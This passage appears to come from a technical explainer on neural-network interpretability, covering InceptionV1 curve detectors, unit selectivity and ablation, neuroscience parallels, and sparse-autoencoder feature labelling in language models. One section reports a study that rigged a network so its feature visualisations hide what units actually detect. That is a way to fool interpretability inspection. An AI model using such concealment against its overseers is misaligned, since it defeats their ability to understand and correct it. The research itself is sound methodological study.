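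Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, concentrated on ten units in a layer called 3b. They separated four claims that people might mean by "this unit detects curves":

- **Causality:** the unit responds to curves, and not to something that often accompanies them.
- **Generality:** it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- **Purity:** it has no meaningful second function.
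- **Family:** together, the units cover every orientation.

### Pictures that maximise a unit's activation

Feature visualisation is a method for making a picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. A computer starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly:

new pixels = old pixels + step size × slope of the activation for each pixel

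The procedure repeats this step many times. For the nine-pixel "vertical-line detector" described earlier, it brightens the middle column and darkens the sides until the picture is a vertical line.

For the curve units, the procedure always produced curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety among the pictures. Cammarata and colleagues consider this causal evidence, because the procedure adds only what raises the unit's activation. The pictures also contained small lines at right angles to the curve, which nobody has fully explained. The units may respond to these lines because wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, or the response may be a side effect of how the network builds the units.

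### Photographs

The picture that activates a unit most strongly reveals little about the unit's ordinary behaviour, so the researchers also tested one unit, 3b:379, on photographs. It was active in 11% of cases, usually weakly. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, and someone who saw only those photographs might have called it a clock detector. To find out what it was responding to, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gives that activation's contribution. The contributions came mainly from the curves in the photographs.

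Cammarata then labelled more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, as curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, or curves more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation. The labels matched different ranges of activation well. But strong activations are so rare that most photographs with suitable curves seemed to activate the unit weakly or not at all.

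The researchers therefore weighted each photograph by the unit's activation, so one with an activation of 500 counted as much as a hundred with an activation of 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. This is plausible, since their analysis of contributions revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and he had begun to see afterimages of curves. But that analysis relies on the unit's own weights, so it can't independently confirm that the photographs contain curves.

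### Drawn curves

When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve unit, its activation gradually fell and the unit with the next preferred orientation became active. Each unit's tuning curve had a single, roughly bell-shaped peak. The researchers then drew curves with varying orientation and curvature. These drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than arcs, and the responses grew as the researchers rounded the angles.

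The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are more fragile than a smooth tuning curve suggests. They also revealed two large gaps in the orientations that the ten units covered. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly filled these gaps.

In the next layer, photographs showed that unit 4a:406 responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Drawn curves alone could have led researchers to mistake it for a detector of upward-facing curves with confusing responses at two other angles.

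### Reading the weights and writing new ones

The curve units in 3b get most of their input from simpler curve and line units. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an earlier unit to a later one. The positive weights lie along an arc if both units respond most strongly to the same orientation, but the weights along the arc are negative if the units respond most strongly to opposite orientations. The pattern rotates with the later unit's preferred orientation.

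In a simplified, invented example, a curve unit takes input from earlier units at five positions along an arc. At each position, the weight is 1 for the unit that matches the arc and −1 for the opposite unit. A full arc activates the matching units at all five positions, for a total of 5. A straight line that touches the arc at one point gives a total of 1. A curve that activates opposite units at three positions gives −3, which the network turns into zero. The weights therefore explain why a curve unit responds weakly to straight edges and not at all to curves facing the other way.

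The researchers also traced the curve units' outgoing weights to units that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. These weights are the projective fields that Lehky and Sejnowski had said one must know to determine what a unit does.

Reading the weights is much more powerful than recording responses, because the weights determine the response to every possible image, while a tuning curve covers only the stimuli someone has tested. However, Olah and colleagues concede that they don't understand the role of many of the smaller weights.

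Finally, the group built curve detectors by hand. They wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, following the algorithm they thought they had found. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared these units with the trained ones on drawn curves and found similar activations across a range of sizes and orientations.

One test of understanding a part is being able to replace it. Lazebnik's imaginary biologists could replace a burnt-out radio part with an identical one without knowing how it worked, and copying a network's trained weights would likewise show little understanding. Writing the weights from a description of the algorithm is a much better test, because the replacement will fail if the description leaves out something important.

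Drawn curves are a fairly easy comparison, though, because they vary in just the ways the researchers already understood. A stricter test measures how well the whole network recognises photographs with the original units, without them, and with the hand-written ones in their place:

share of performance restored = (accuracy with replacements − accuracy without the units) / (original accuracy − accuracy without the units)

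If accuracy were 70% with the trained units, 66% without them and 69% with the replacements, the replacements would have restored three-quarters of the loss. Even a full recovery would not prove that the trained units use the same algorithm as the replacements, since different circuits can compute the same function. The evidence that they do comes from reading the trained weights.

### Could the claims be proved wrong?

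In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Facebook researchers Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability relied too much on intuition. They listed work by Olah's group among studies that based claims about single units on pictures or qualitative descriptions. A vivid picture can make people feel they understand a unit whether or not it is accurate. In an example they take from Ferenc Huszár, a unit responds to images of random static, but a search for its best input may produce a plain grey square.

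Leavitt and Morcos also consider finding a unit that prefers some feature to be weak evidence on its own. They show how to make the vague claim that such units are the "foundation" of a network's function testable. If curve-selective units are necessary for accuracy, removing them should reduce accuracy on images with round objects, and removing the most selective units should reduce it the most. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a curve-selective combination should reduce accuracy more than removing single units.

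Olah and colleagues had argued earlier that year that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The hand-written units are a good example, since they could have failed to respond like the originals. This test answers the criticism for the units' responses. But similar responses to drawn curves don't show how much the network's accuracy depends on these ten units, which Leavitt and Morcos's experiment would measure.

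*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that research on causes and mechanisms comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than other interpretability work. It argues that a properly falsifiable claim also needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, and that current causal methods often don't meet these requirements.

### When feature visualisations mislead

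Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that feature visualisations can be faked. They added to InceptionV1 a small classifier that could tell photographs from artificial pictures with 99.49% accuracy. A circuit then used the classifier to switch between two behaviours, so that one unit, for example, could respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualisation showed a doughnut. When they changed the visualisations of the entire last layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

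A second experiment is more relevant to the curve units, because nobody had tampered with the network that the OpenAI group studied. Geirhos and colleagues made visualisations of ordinary last-layer units, each of which stands for a known category such as "cat". They then compared how each visualisation and real photographs of its category activated earlier layers. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the activations were only about as similar as those from photographs of different categories. A picture can therefore activate the "cat" unit strongly without being processed much like a photograph of a cat.

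They also proved that a unit's most and least effective inputs are not enough to predict its other responses. For instance, two units might both give 6 for a vertical line, their most effective input, but one might give 2 for a single bright pixel and the other 5. For neural networks in general, someone who knows only the two extremes may be unable to predict even whether a new input will give an activation nearer the maximum or the minimum.

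These results don't overturn the findings about curves. The experiment on ordinary units tested the last layer, whereas the curve units are much closer to the input, and the researchers who studied the curve units also checked their visualisations against photographs, drawings and weights. But the results weaken the claim that visualisation establishes causality. A visualisation shows that an artificial curve can activate a unit, but a photograph might activate the same unit for another reason. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore, but not to confirm a hypothesis.

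They also give reason to doubt the suggestion, made at the end of *Curve Detectors*, that researchers can usually grasp a unit's main function at a glance from visualisations and example photographs. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), experiments have found that photographs help people understand image networks more than visualisations do. Newer methods try to make visualisations more realistic. *VITAL* (2025), for example, produces visualisations that cause activations similar to those caused by real images, instead of maximising one unit's activation.

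### Ten units or one representation?

Later studies have reproduced the tuning curves and filled in the gaps, but have also raised doubts about whether single units are the right thing to name. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations with a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a weighted combination of units. Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded at orientations that no single unit covered. One double-curve unit separated mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer active features. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey.

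Olah and colleagues suspected that different networks learn similar features and circuits, but could offer only anecdotal evidence. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds evidence from a vision transformer, a very different kind of network, by tracing how it combines line detectors into curve detectors, as InceptionV1 does.

In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, repeated the test with drawn curves, using a method for finding groups of directions. A single group was active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the group's activity was mostly a sum of three waves, which repeated once, twice and three times per turn and accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

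A unit can get a narrow tuning curve by adding such waves. In the invented example below, θ is the angle from the preferred orientation, and negative sums become zero.

| Angle from preferred orientation | cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ | cos θ + 2 cos 2θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 3 |
| 45° | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 |

The first unit looks like a clean curve detector. The second also responds weakly to curves facing the opposite way, as some units in the layers before 3b do. Fel and colleagues say some curve units repeat their response every 180 degrees because they use the second wave.

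They see the original ten units and Gorton's features as slices of one continuous representation of orientation. This explains the gaps well, because a few slices need not cover the whole circle. But InceptionV1 sets negative sums to zero separately for each unit, so the individual units still affect what it computes. The new evidence also consists of activations. It would be more convincing if removing the whole group damaged the recognition of round objects more than removing the ten units did. Leavitt and Morcos proposed a similar comparison in 2020.

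### Why researchers have studied so few units this closely

The OpenAI group expected to understand the curve units in a week but spent months on them. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 units, according to *Thread*, the introduction to the group's series of articles (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020). At two months for every ten units, one team would need about 167 years to study them all.

Curves were also unusually easy to test, because researchers can draw one from two numbers. To test a dog-head unit in the same way, they need a three-dimensional model of a dog. The group did extend the approach to one less obvious family in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which presents tuning curves for units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse patterns on the other.

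Many other units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, and reading it no longer reveals a clear algorithm. Olah and colleagues regarded such units as a major obstacle to their programme, and Gorton turned from single units to sparse autoencoders mainly because of them.

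## Selective units and what happens when they are removed

A clean tuning curve shows that a unit responds to something, but Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to also test whether the network needs that unit. Neuroscientists face the same question about cells that track an animal's decisions. In both fields, the usual test is to remove the selective units or cells and see whether performance gets worse.

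Someone who says that a selective unit "matters" could be making any of three claims:

1. The information is present. An observer could use the unit's activity to tell, for example, whether a photograph shows a bed. Recording and decoding are enough to establish this.
2. The part is needed. The system does worse at some task without it, which researchers can test by ablation.
3. The part has a stated role, such as telling later layers that there is a bed in the picture. Ablation alone can't establish this, because parts with very different jobs can be necessary for the same task.

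For Donkey Kong, for instance, the second claim was true of the transistors whose removal stopped only that game, but their role was more like carrying a digit in addition.

### Measuring selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience to measure how strongly a unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

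Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. The table shows the calculation for two invented units.

| Class | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 8 |
| Cat | 3 | 8 |
| Car | 1 | 0 |
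| Boat | 0 | 0 |
| Plane | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the classes other than dog | 1 | 2 |
| Selectivity | 7/9 = 0.78 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Unit B is better at separating animals from vehicles, but it has the lower score. The index used earlier for bar orientation, which compares the strongest response with the weakest, would give both units a 1. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score on their index.

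A score also depends on which alternatives the researchers include. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) measures how strongly a neuron's activity is associated with each of many concepts, then defines its selectivity for one concept as that concept's share of the total. If the association is 0.2 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of eight other diagnoses, the neuron's selectivity for heart failure is 0.2/1.0, or 0.2. With only two of the other diagnoses included, it would be 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Knauer and colleagues saw this effect in a network that made predictions about emergency patients. Neurons scored higher for the 24 broad groups of diagnoses than for the hundreds of narrower ones.

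### Parietal cells that track a decision

In a common experiment on decisions, a monkey watches a moving pattern and reports which way most of it is moving by looking at one of two targets. While the monkey watches, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, gradually raise or lower their firing, faster when the motion is stronger. This looks like a running total of the evidence, so neuroscientists had proposed that LIP either adds up signals from the motion area MT or reflects a total that another area computes.

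Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from neurons in both areas. They calculated each neuron's choice probability, which is the chance that, for the same stimulus, the neuron fires more on a trial that ends in its preferred choice than on one that ends in the other choice. A value of 0.5 means the firing doesn't predict the choice. They then silenced each area in turn by injecting muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, and used electrodes to check that it had worked.

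| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7%, which could be chance |

Activity in LIP tracked the monkeys' choices much more closely than activity in MT did, yet the monkeys judged motion about as well after a drug silenced part of LIP. But in another task, where they could freely choose either of two remembered targets, the drug made them choose the one on the side opposite the injection less often.

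Katz and colleagues accepted that other areas might take over when LIP is silent, although they found no sign of this within or across sessions. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found such compensation in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*. They silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz's group, in four monkeys, and followed the effect from trial to trial. At first, the monkeys were right only about 60% of the time when the correct target was on the side opposite the silenced area, compared with 80 to 100% when it was on the same side. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500, even though the cells were still silent. In three of the monkeys, it was also weaker in later sessions.

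Averaging over a whole session could easily hide such an effect. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". LIP can contribute to a decision even if other areas can soon compensate for its loss.

Their results are good evidence that LIP influences choices, but weaker evidence that it adds up information about motion. Silencing LIP mainly biased the monkeys against one side, and the effect on their sensitivity varied between animals. A monkey that partly neglected one side of space would show the same bias. The position of the stimulus may also matter, since in both studies the silenced part of LIP corresponded to the location of a target, not the motion. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which silencing LIP showed that it has a causal role in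 evaluating the stimulus itself.

### Decoding without the selective cells

Researchers can also remove selective cells from an analysis while leaving the brain intact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex in which Mattia Rigotti and colleagues could still decode task variables after excluding the individually selective neurons. Researchers could likewise still decode position from image networks without their most place-like units.

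Cells with mixed selectivity help explain how this is possible. The table gives an invented cell's firing rate, in spikes per second, for two objects in two tasks.

| | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Object 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The cell's average firing rate is the same for both objects, so its selectivity for objects is 0. But anyone who knows which task the monkey is doing can tell from the cell's firing which object the monkey is seeing.

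This is nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that the response is not just an effect of the object added to an effect of the task. It gives later cells something that single-variable cells can't. Suppose the monkey must look left for object 1 in task A and object 2 in task B, and right in the other two cases. A readout can get the answer from this one cell. But if it has only cells that respond to the object alone or the task alone, any weighted sum of their activity has the form

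sum = amount for the object + amount for the task

The two "left" sums then add up to the same total as the two "right" sums, because each pair contains both objects and both tasks. So no threshold can have both "left" sums above it and both "right" sums below it.

*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the two regions while monkeys did a memory task. Neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity were more common in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal areas, which included the lateral intraparietal area (LIP).

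Rigotti's result concerns only the first claim, that information is present. A monkey might still rely on its selective cells, even though an experimenter can decode the information without them.

### Removing units from image networks

Morcos and colleagues tested the second claim in artificial networks. They set units' activations to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage removing it caused, with a rank correlation of 0.095 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

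Units in later layers are more selective, and removing units from early layers does more damage, so pooling the layers could by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage. Morcos and colleagues therefore also analysed each layer separately. They found the negative correlation mostly in the early layers and no relationship in the later ones. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that searching for the input that most activates a single unit, as feature visualisation does, may be misleading.

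In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) measured selectivity for classes such as "dog" and left open whether their result also holds for features such as curves. They cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units with strong orientation selectivity did more damage than removing units with weak selectivity. The finding about classes therefore isn't a good reason to dismiss curve detectors.

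Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment on a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. One unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on bedrooms by 15 percentage points and on youth hostels by 23.

Each of the 365 classes of place had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. Losing 23 points in one class and 15 in another lowers that average by 38/365, or about 0.1 points. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which hides the damage further. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports such improvements in another image network after removing a tenth or a quarter of the filters in a layer.

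Overall and per-class accuracy can even rank two units in opposite orders, as in this invented example with ten classes.

| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Without a selective unit | Without an unselective unit |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Each of the other nine classes | 0 | 5 |
| Overall | 3 | 5 |
| Worst-hit class | 30 | 5 |

Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in the real network. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal tended to affect overall accuracy and the more it tended to harm the worst-hit class. Their measurements agree with those of Morcos and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about which measurement shows that a unit is important.

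Per-class results need careful interpretation, because the worst-hit of 365 classes will look bad after almost any removal. The results are more convincing when the damage fits the unit's label. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. But Leavitt and Morcos point out that the class whose accuracy falls isn't always the one the unit responds to most strongly.

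Removing several units at once does more damage. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that a class depended on most, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference. The researchers chose the units by how much accuracy fell when each was removed, so the experiment shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units, but not that those units were the selective ones.

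Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the original result for single units, but when they removed many units together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial. Redundancy among the units could explain the difference. Hu and colleagues also cite Bau and colleagues (2020), who found units with interpretable meanings and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them.

### Training a network to be less selective

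A network's weights develop with all its units in place. Removing a unit afterwards therefore can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. They added a second term:

loss = error − α × average selectivity of the units

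When α is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity; a positive α has the opposite effect. The selectivity term excludes the output layer, where each unit has to prefer one class for the network to give its answer.

Reducing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than 2%. In another, average selectivity could fall to about 40% of its usual level without affecting accuracy, and to about 5% with a loss of only about 2%. Increasing selectivity, even slightly, made every network worse.

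The new term could have lowered the selectivity of single units without removing it from combinations of units. Suppose one unit outputs 6 for dogs and 5 for everything else, and a second outputs 5 for dogs and 6 for everything else. Both have a selectivity below 0.1, but subtracting the second from the first gives 1 for dogs and −1 for everything else. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity, and found that these had become less selective too.

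So networks can recognise images with very little class selectivity. Ordinary networks may still use the selective units they have, just as a right-handed person writes with the right hand even though they could have learned to write with the left.

### Face units and the human brain

More recent work has studied units that prefer broad categories, such as faces and scenes, for which the human brain has specialised areas. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found units for faces, bodies, scenes and words in networks trained on unlabelled photographs. Removing different groups of these units impaired recognition in different, specific ways. This fits Zhou's results and suggests that at least some selective groups do separate jobs.

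In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) looked for category-selective units in 35 trained networks, using the same pictures that neuroscientists use to find face, body and scene areas with fMRI. A unit counted as a face unit if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. All the trained networks had category-selective units. None of the 20 untrained networks met the strict threshold for faces, bodies and scenes. Some units passed a looser threshold, but their preferences often did not hold for new pictures. Place-like units, by contrast, do appear in untrained networks, so a random-network control can give different results for different kinds of selectivity.

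They then compared responses to individual photographs, because a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to everything, but slightly more to faces, can both count as face units. In people, the main face area responded to 515 photographs in nearly the same way from person to person, with a correlation of about 0.98 after correcting for noise. Even in the best network, the face units' correlation with that area was about 0.3 lower. The face units' responses also differed more between human and animal faces than the brain area's did, and the units identified as face units varied greatly with the set of test pictures used.

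Finally, Dipani and Ratan Murty trained readouts to predict the human fMRI responses from the networks' activations. Leaving out the selective units had little effect on the predictions, while predictions from those units alone were much worse. Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. But the experiment measured how well an outside readout could predict fMRI responses, not how much worse the networks did at their own task, so it is closer to Rigotti's analysis than to Zhou's.

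### When the rest of the system reacts

An ablation changes more than the part it removes. Hu and colleagues describe a 2015 study of zebra finches by Timothy Otchy and colleagues, in which suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupted the birds' singing at once. Permanently destroying the region also disrupted it, but the birds later recovered.

The birds should not have recovered if the region were indispensable for song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, much as a person leaning on a wall falls over if someone takes it away, but can stand without one. An experimenter who tried only sudden silencing would have overestimated how much the birds need the region. The monkeys' rapid adjustment could lead to the opposite error, making LIP seem irrelevant.

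Language models can compensate for removed parts without any learning, an effect researchers call self-repair. When Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) removed attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, later parts of the model partly made up for the loss. How much they made up for varied from one input to the next.

For example, suppose a head adds 4 to the score of the correct next word, and a later part adds 1. When the head is removed, the later part adds 3.5 instead, so the score falls from 5 to 3.5. Someone who measured only the final score would see a loss of 1.5 and greatly underestimate the head's normal contribution of 4. Measuring the later part's contribution as well would reveal the compensation.

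The damage also depends on how units are removed. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. This makes sense if the units are usually silent, because zero is then what the rest of the network normally receives from them. Their average may be a value they rarely take, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual signal rather than the missing information.

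### Testing a stated role

To test the third claim, researchers need to state what a part does and predict what should follow. If Zhou's bed unit signals that a bed is visible, removing it should lower accuracy more on photographs of bedrooms with a visible bed than on those without one. Raising its activation on a picture of an empty room should make the network more likely to answer "bedroom" or "youth hostel". If the unit instead responds to some texture common in bedding, it should also respond to a pile of blankets in a shop, and removing it should affect the network's answer there. A fall in accuracy on bedrooms fits both accounts, so researchers can't use that result alone to distinguish them.

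Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain fired in patterns that predicted the movement. Each side might have maintained this activity alone, both might have held copies of it, or each might have depended on the other. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side. Its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. The results suggest that either side can hold the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. An experimenter who silenced only one side and checked only whether the mouse still moved correctly could have concluded that this side had no part in the plan.

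## Labelled features in language models

Li's group needed an experiment designed specifically to find out what each side of a mouse's motor area contributes to a plan. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has far too many parts for researchers to design an experiment for each. Instead, they have labelled millions of parts by finding what activates each one most and naming it after that. Tests since 2021 have shown that these labels are often less informative than they look.

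### How a label is made

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. To label a unit, researchers run many texts through the model, pick out the ones that activate the unit most, and name what those texts have in common. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had one language model, GPT-4, label the units of another, GPT-2. This has become common practice, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025).

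Each step has a counterpart in the mapping of a visual cell.

| Step | Visual cell | Unit in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose stimuli | The experimenter draws bars and varies one property at a time | The researcher uses texts that people happened to write |
| Record | Spikes, averaged over repeated presentations | One exact activation for each token |
| Summarise | The response to every stimulus, including weak responses | Mostly the texts with the highest activations |
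| Name | The property that the experimenter varied | Whatever a reader finds in common |
| Check | Show the cell new stimuli | Ask a language model to predict from the label where the unit is active |

The choice of stimuli matters most. When an experimenter rotates a bar and changes nothing else, a reliable change in a neuron's firing must come from the angle. But ten texts that activate a unit in a language model may share a sentence structure, a length and a source as well as a topic. A reader can name the unit after any of these, and the procedure does not show which name is right.

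### One unit, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a label can depend on the collection of texts. They used BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by today's standards, to turn each of 624,712 sentences from four collections into a list of 768 activations. In three of the collections, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were as follows.

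| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They began with a date and described an event |
| Novels | A character took something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who had only the Quora questions would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are weighted sums of all the units with random weights. So a unit was no easier to label than an arbitrary mixture of units. Across the four collections, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

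Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to be close together and resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the group of sentences that lies furthest differs between collections. In novels, 27% of the pairs of words and units tested had a steady trend, meaning that the word became steadily more or less common as the unit's activation rose. Some patterns did extend beyond a single collection, but only 7.4% of pairs had a steady trend in both novels and Wikipedia passages. The researchers recommended testing every label on several collections.

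### From units to features

Single units are hard to label partly because a layer may represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. This can work if few of the concepts occur at the same time. In the invented example below, two units represent three concepts.

| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| France | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

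If we treat the two activations as the coordinates of a point, the three concepts lie in directions 120 degrees apart. Anyone who knows these directions can tell which concept is present, even though neither unit stands for a single concept.

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to find the missing curve detectors, search for such directions. An autoencoder turns a layer's activations, h, into a much longer list, z, of mostly zeros, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

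z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and each column of W₂ is that feature's direction. The W's and b's are weights and constants that training adjusts to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty for active features)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations, ĥ, are from the real ones. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the few largest numbers in z. The idea is the same as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of natural images, with activations in place of pixels.

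In the example, a successful autoencoder would have three features, one for each concept. An autoencoder for a real model has tens of thousands, and researchers usually label each feature by collecting the texts that activate it most. Features are better candidates for meaningful parts than units are, but researchers still label them with the method that failed for unit 221.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

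If the labels describe what a model has learned, a model with random weights should be much harder to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this random-network control on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

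- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with random weights of about the same size as the trained ones;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the input;
- a trained model that received a fresh random list each time a token occurred, so that "dog" in one sentence had nothing in common with "dog" in the next.

The researchers trained autoencoders on several layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each feature based on the texts that activated it most strongly. To score the label, they marked tokens in new texts and had Llama use the label to identify which of the marked tokens activated the feature.

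In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained version narrowed as the models got larger.

The version with inconsistent tokens suggests why. An ordinary random network gives "Stark" the same list of numbers each time the token appears, and this information survives the random weights, as it did in Luo's untrained image networks. An autoencoder can then find a direction for "Stark". In one fully random network, a feature's top texts mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The feature was real in that it consistently responded to a token, but the automatic label gave it an abstract meaning, describing nouns for people or entities that have authority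 over something.

Labels for features in trained models can also go beyond the evidence. One feature had a label about economic concepts, growth and progress, but in all three of the top texts that Heap and colleagues print, it was active on the word "Development".

They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. To compare how abstract the features were, they measured the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens:

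H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first token's share of the feature's total activation, and so on. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of about 1.4. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but features in random networks mostly still responded to one or a few tokens. Some features in the trained model responded to many tokens and still had labels that scored well, as one would expect of features for abstract concepts.

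Earlier controls had produced results more favourable to autoencoders. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models of chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a single word is already rare and meaningful, whereas a useful idea in chess may not appear as directly in the input.

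The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still cites it by that name. The newer title fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that a high average label score is weak evidence of learning, because much of the score can come from the text itself.

### The dead salmon

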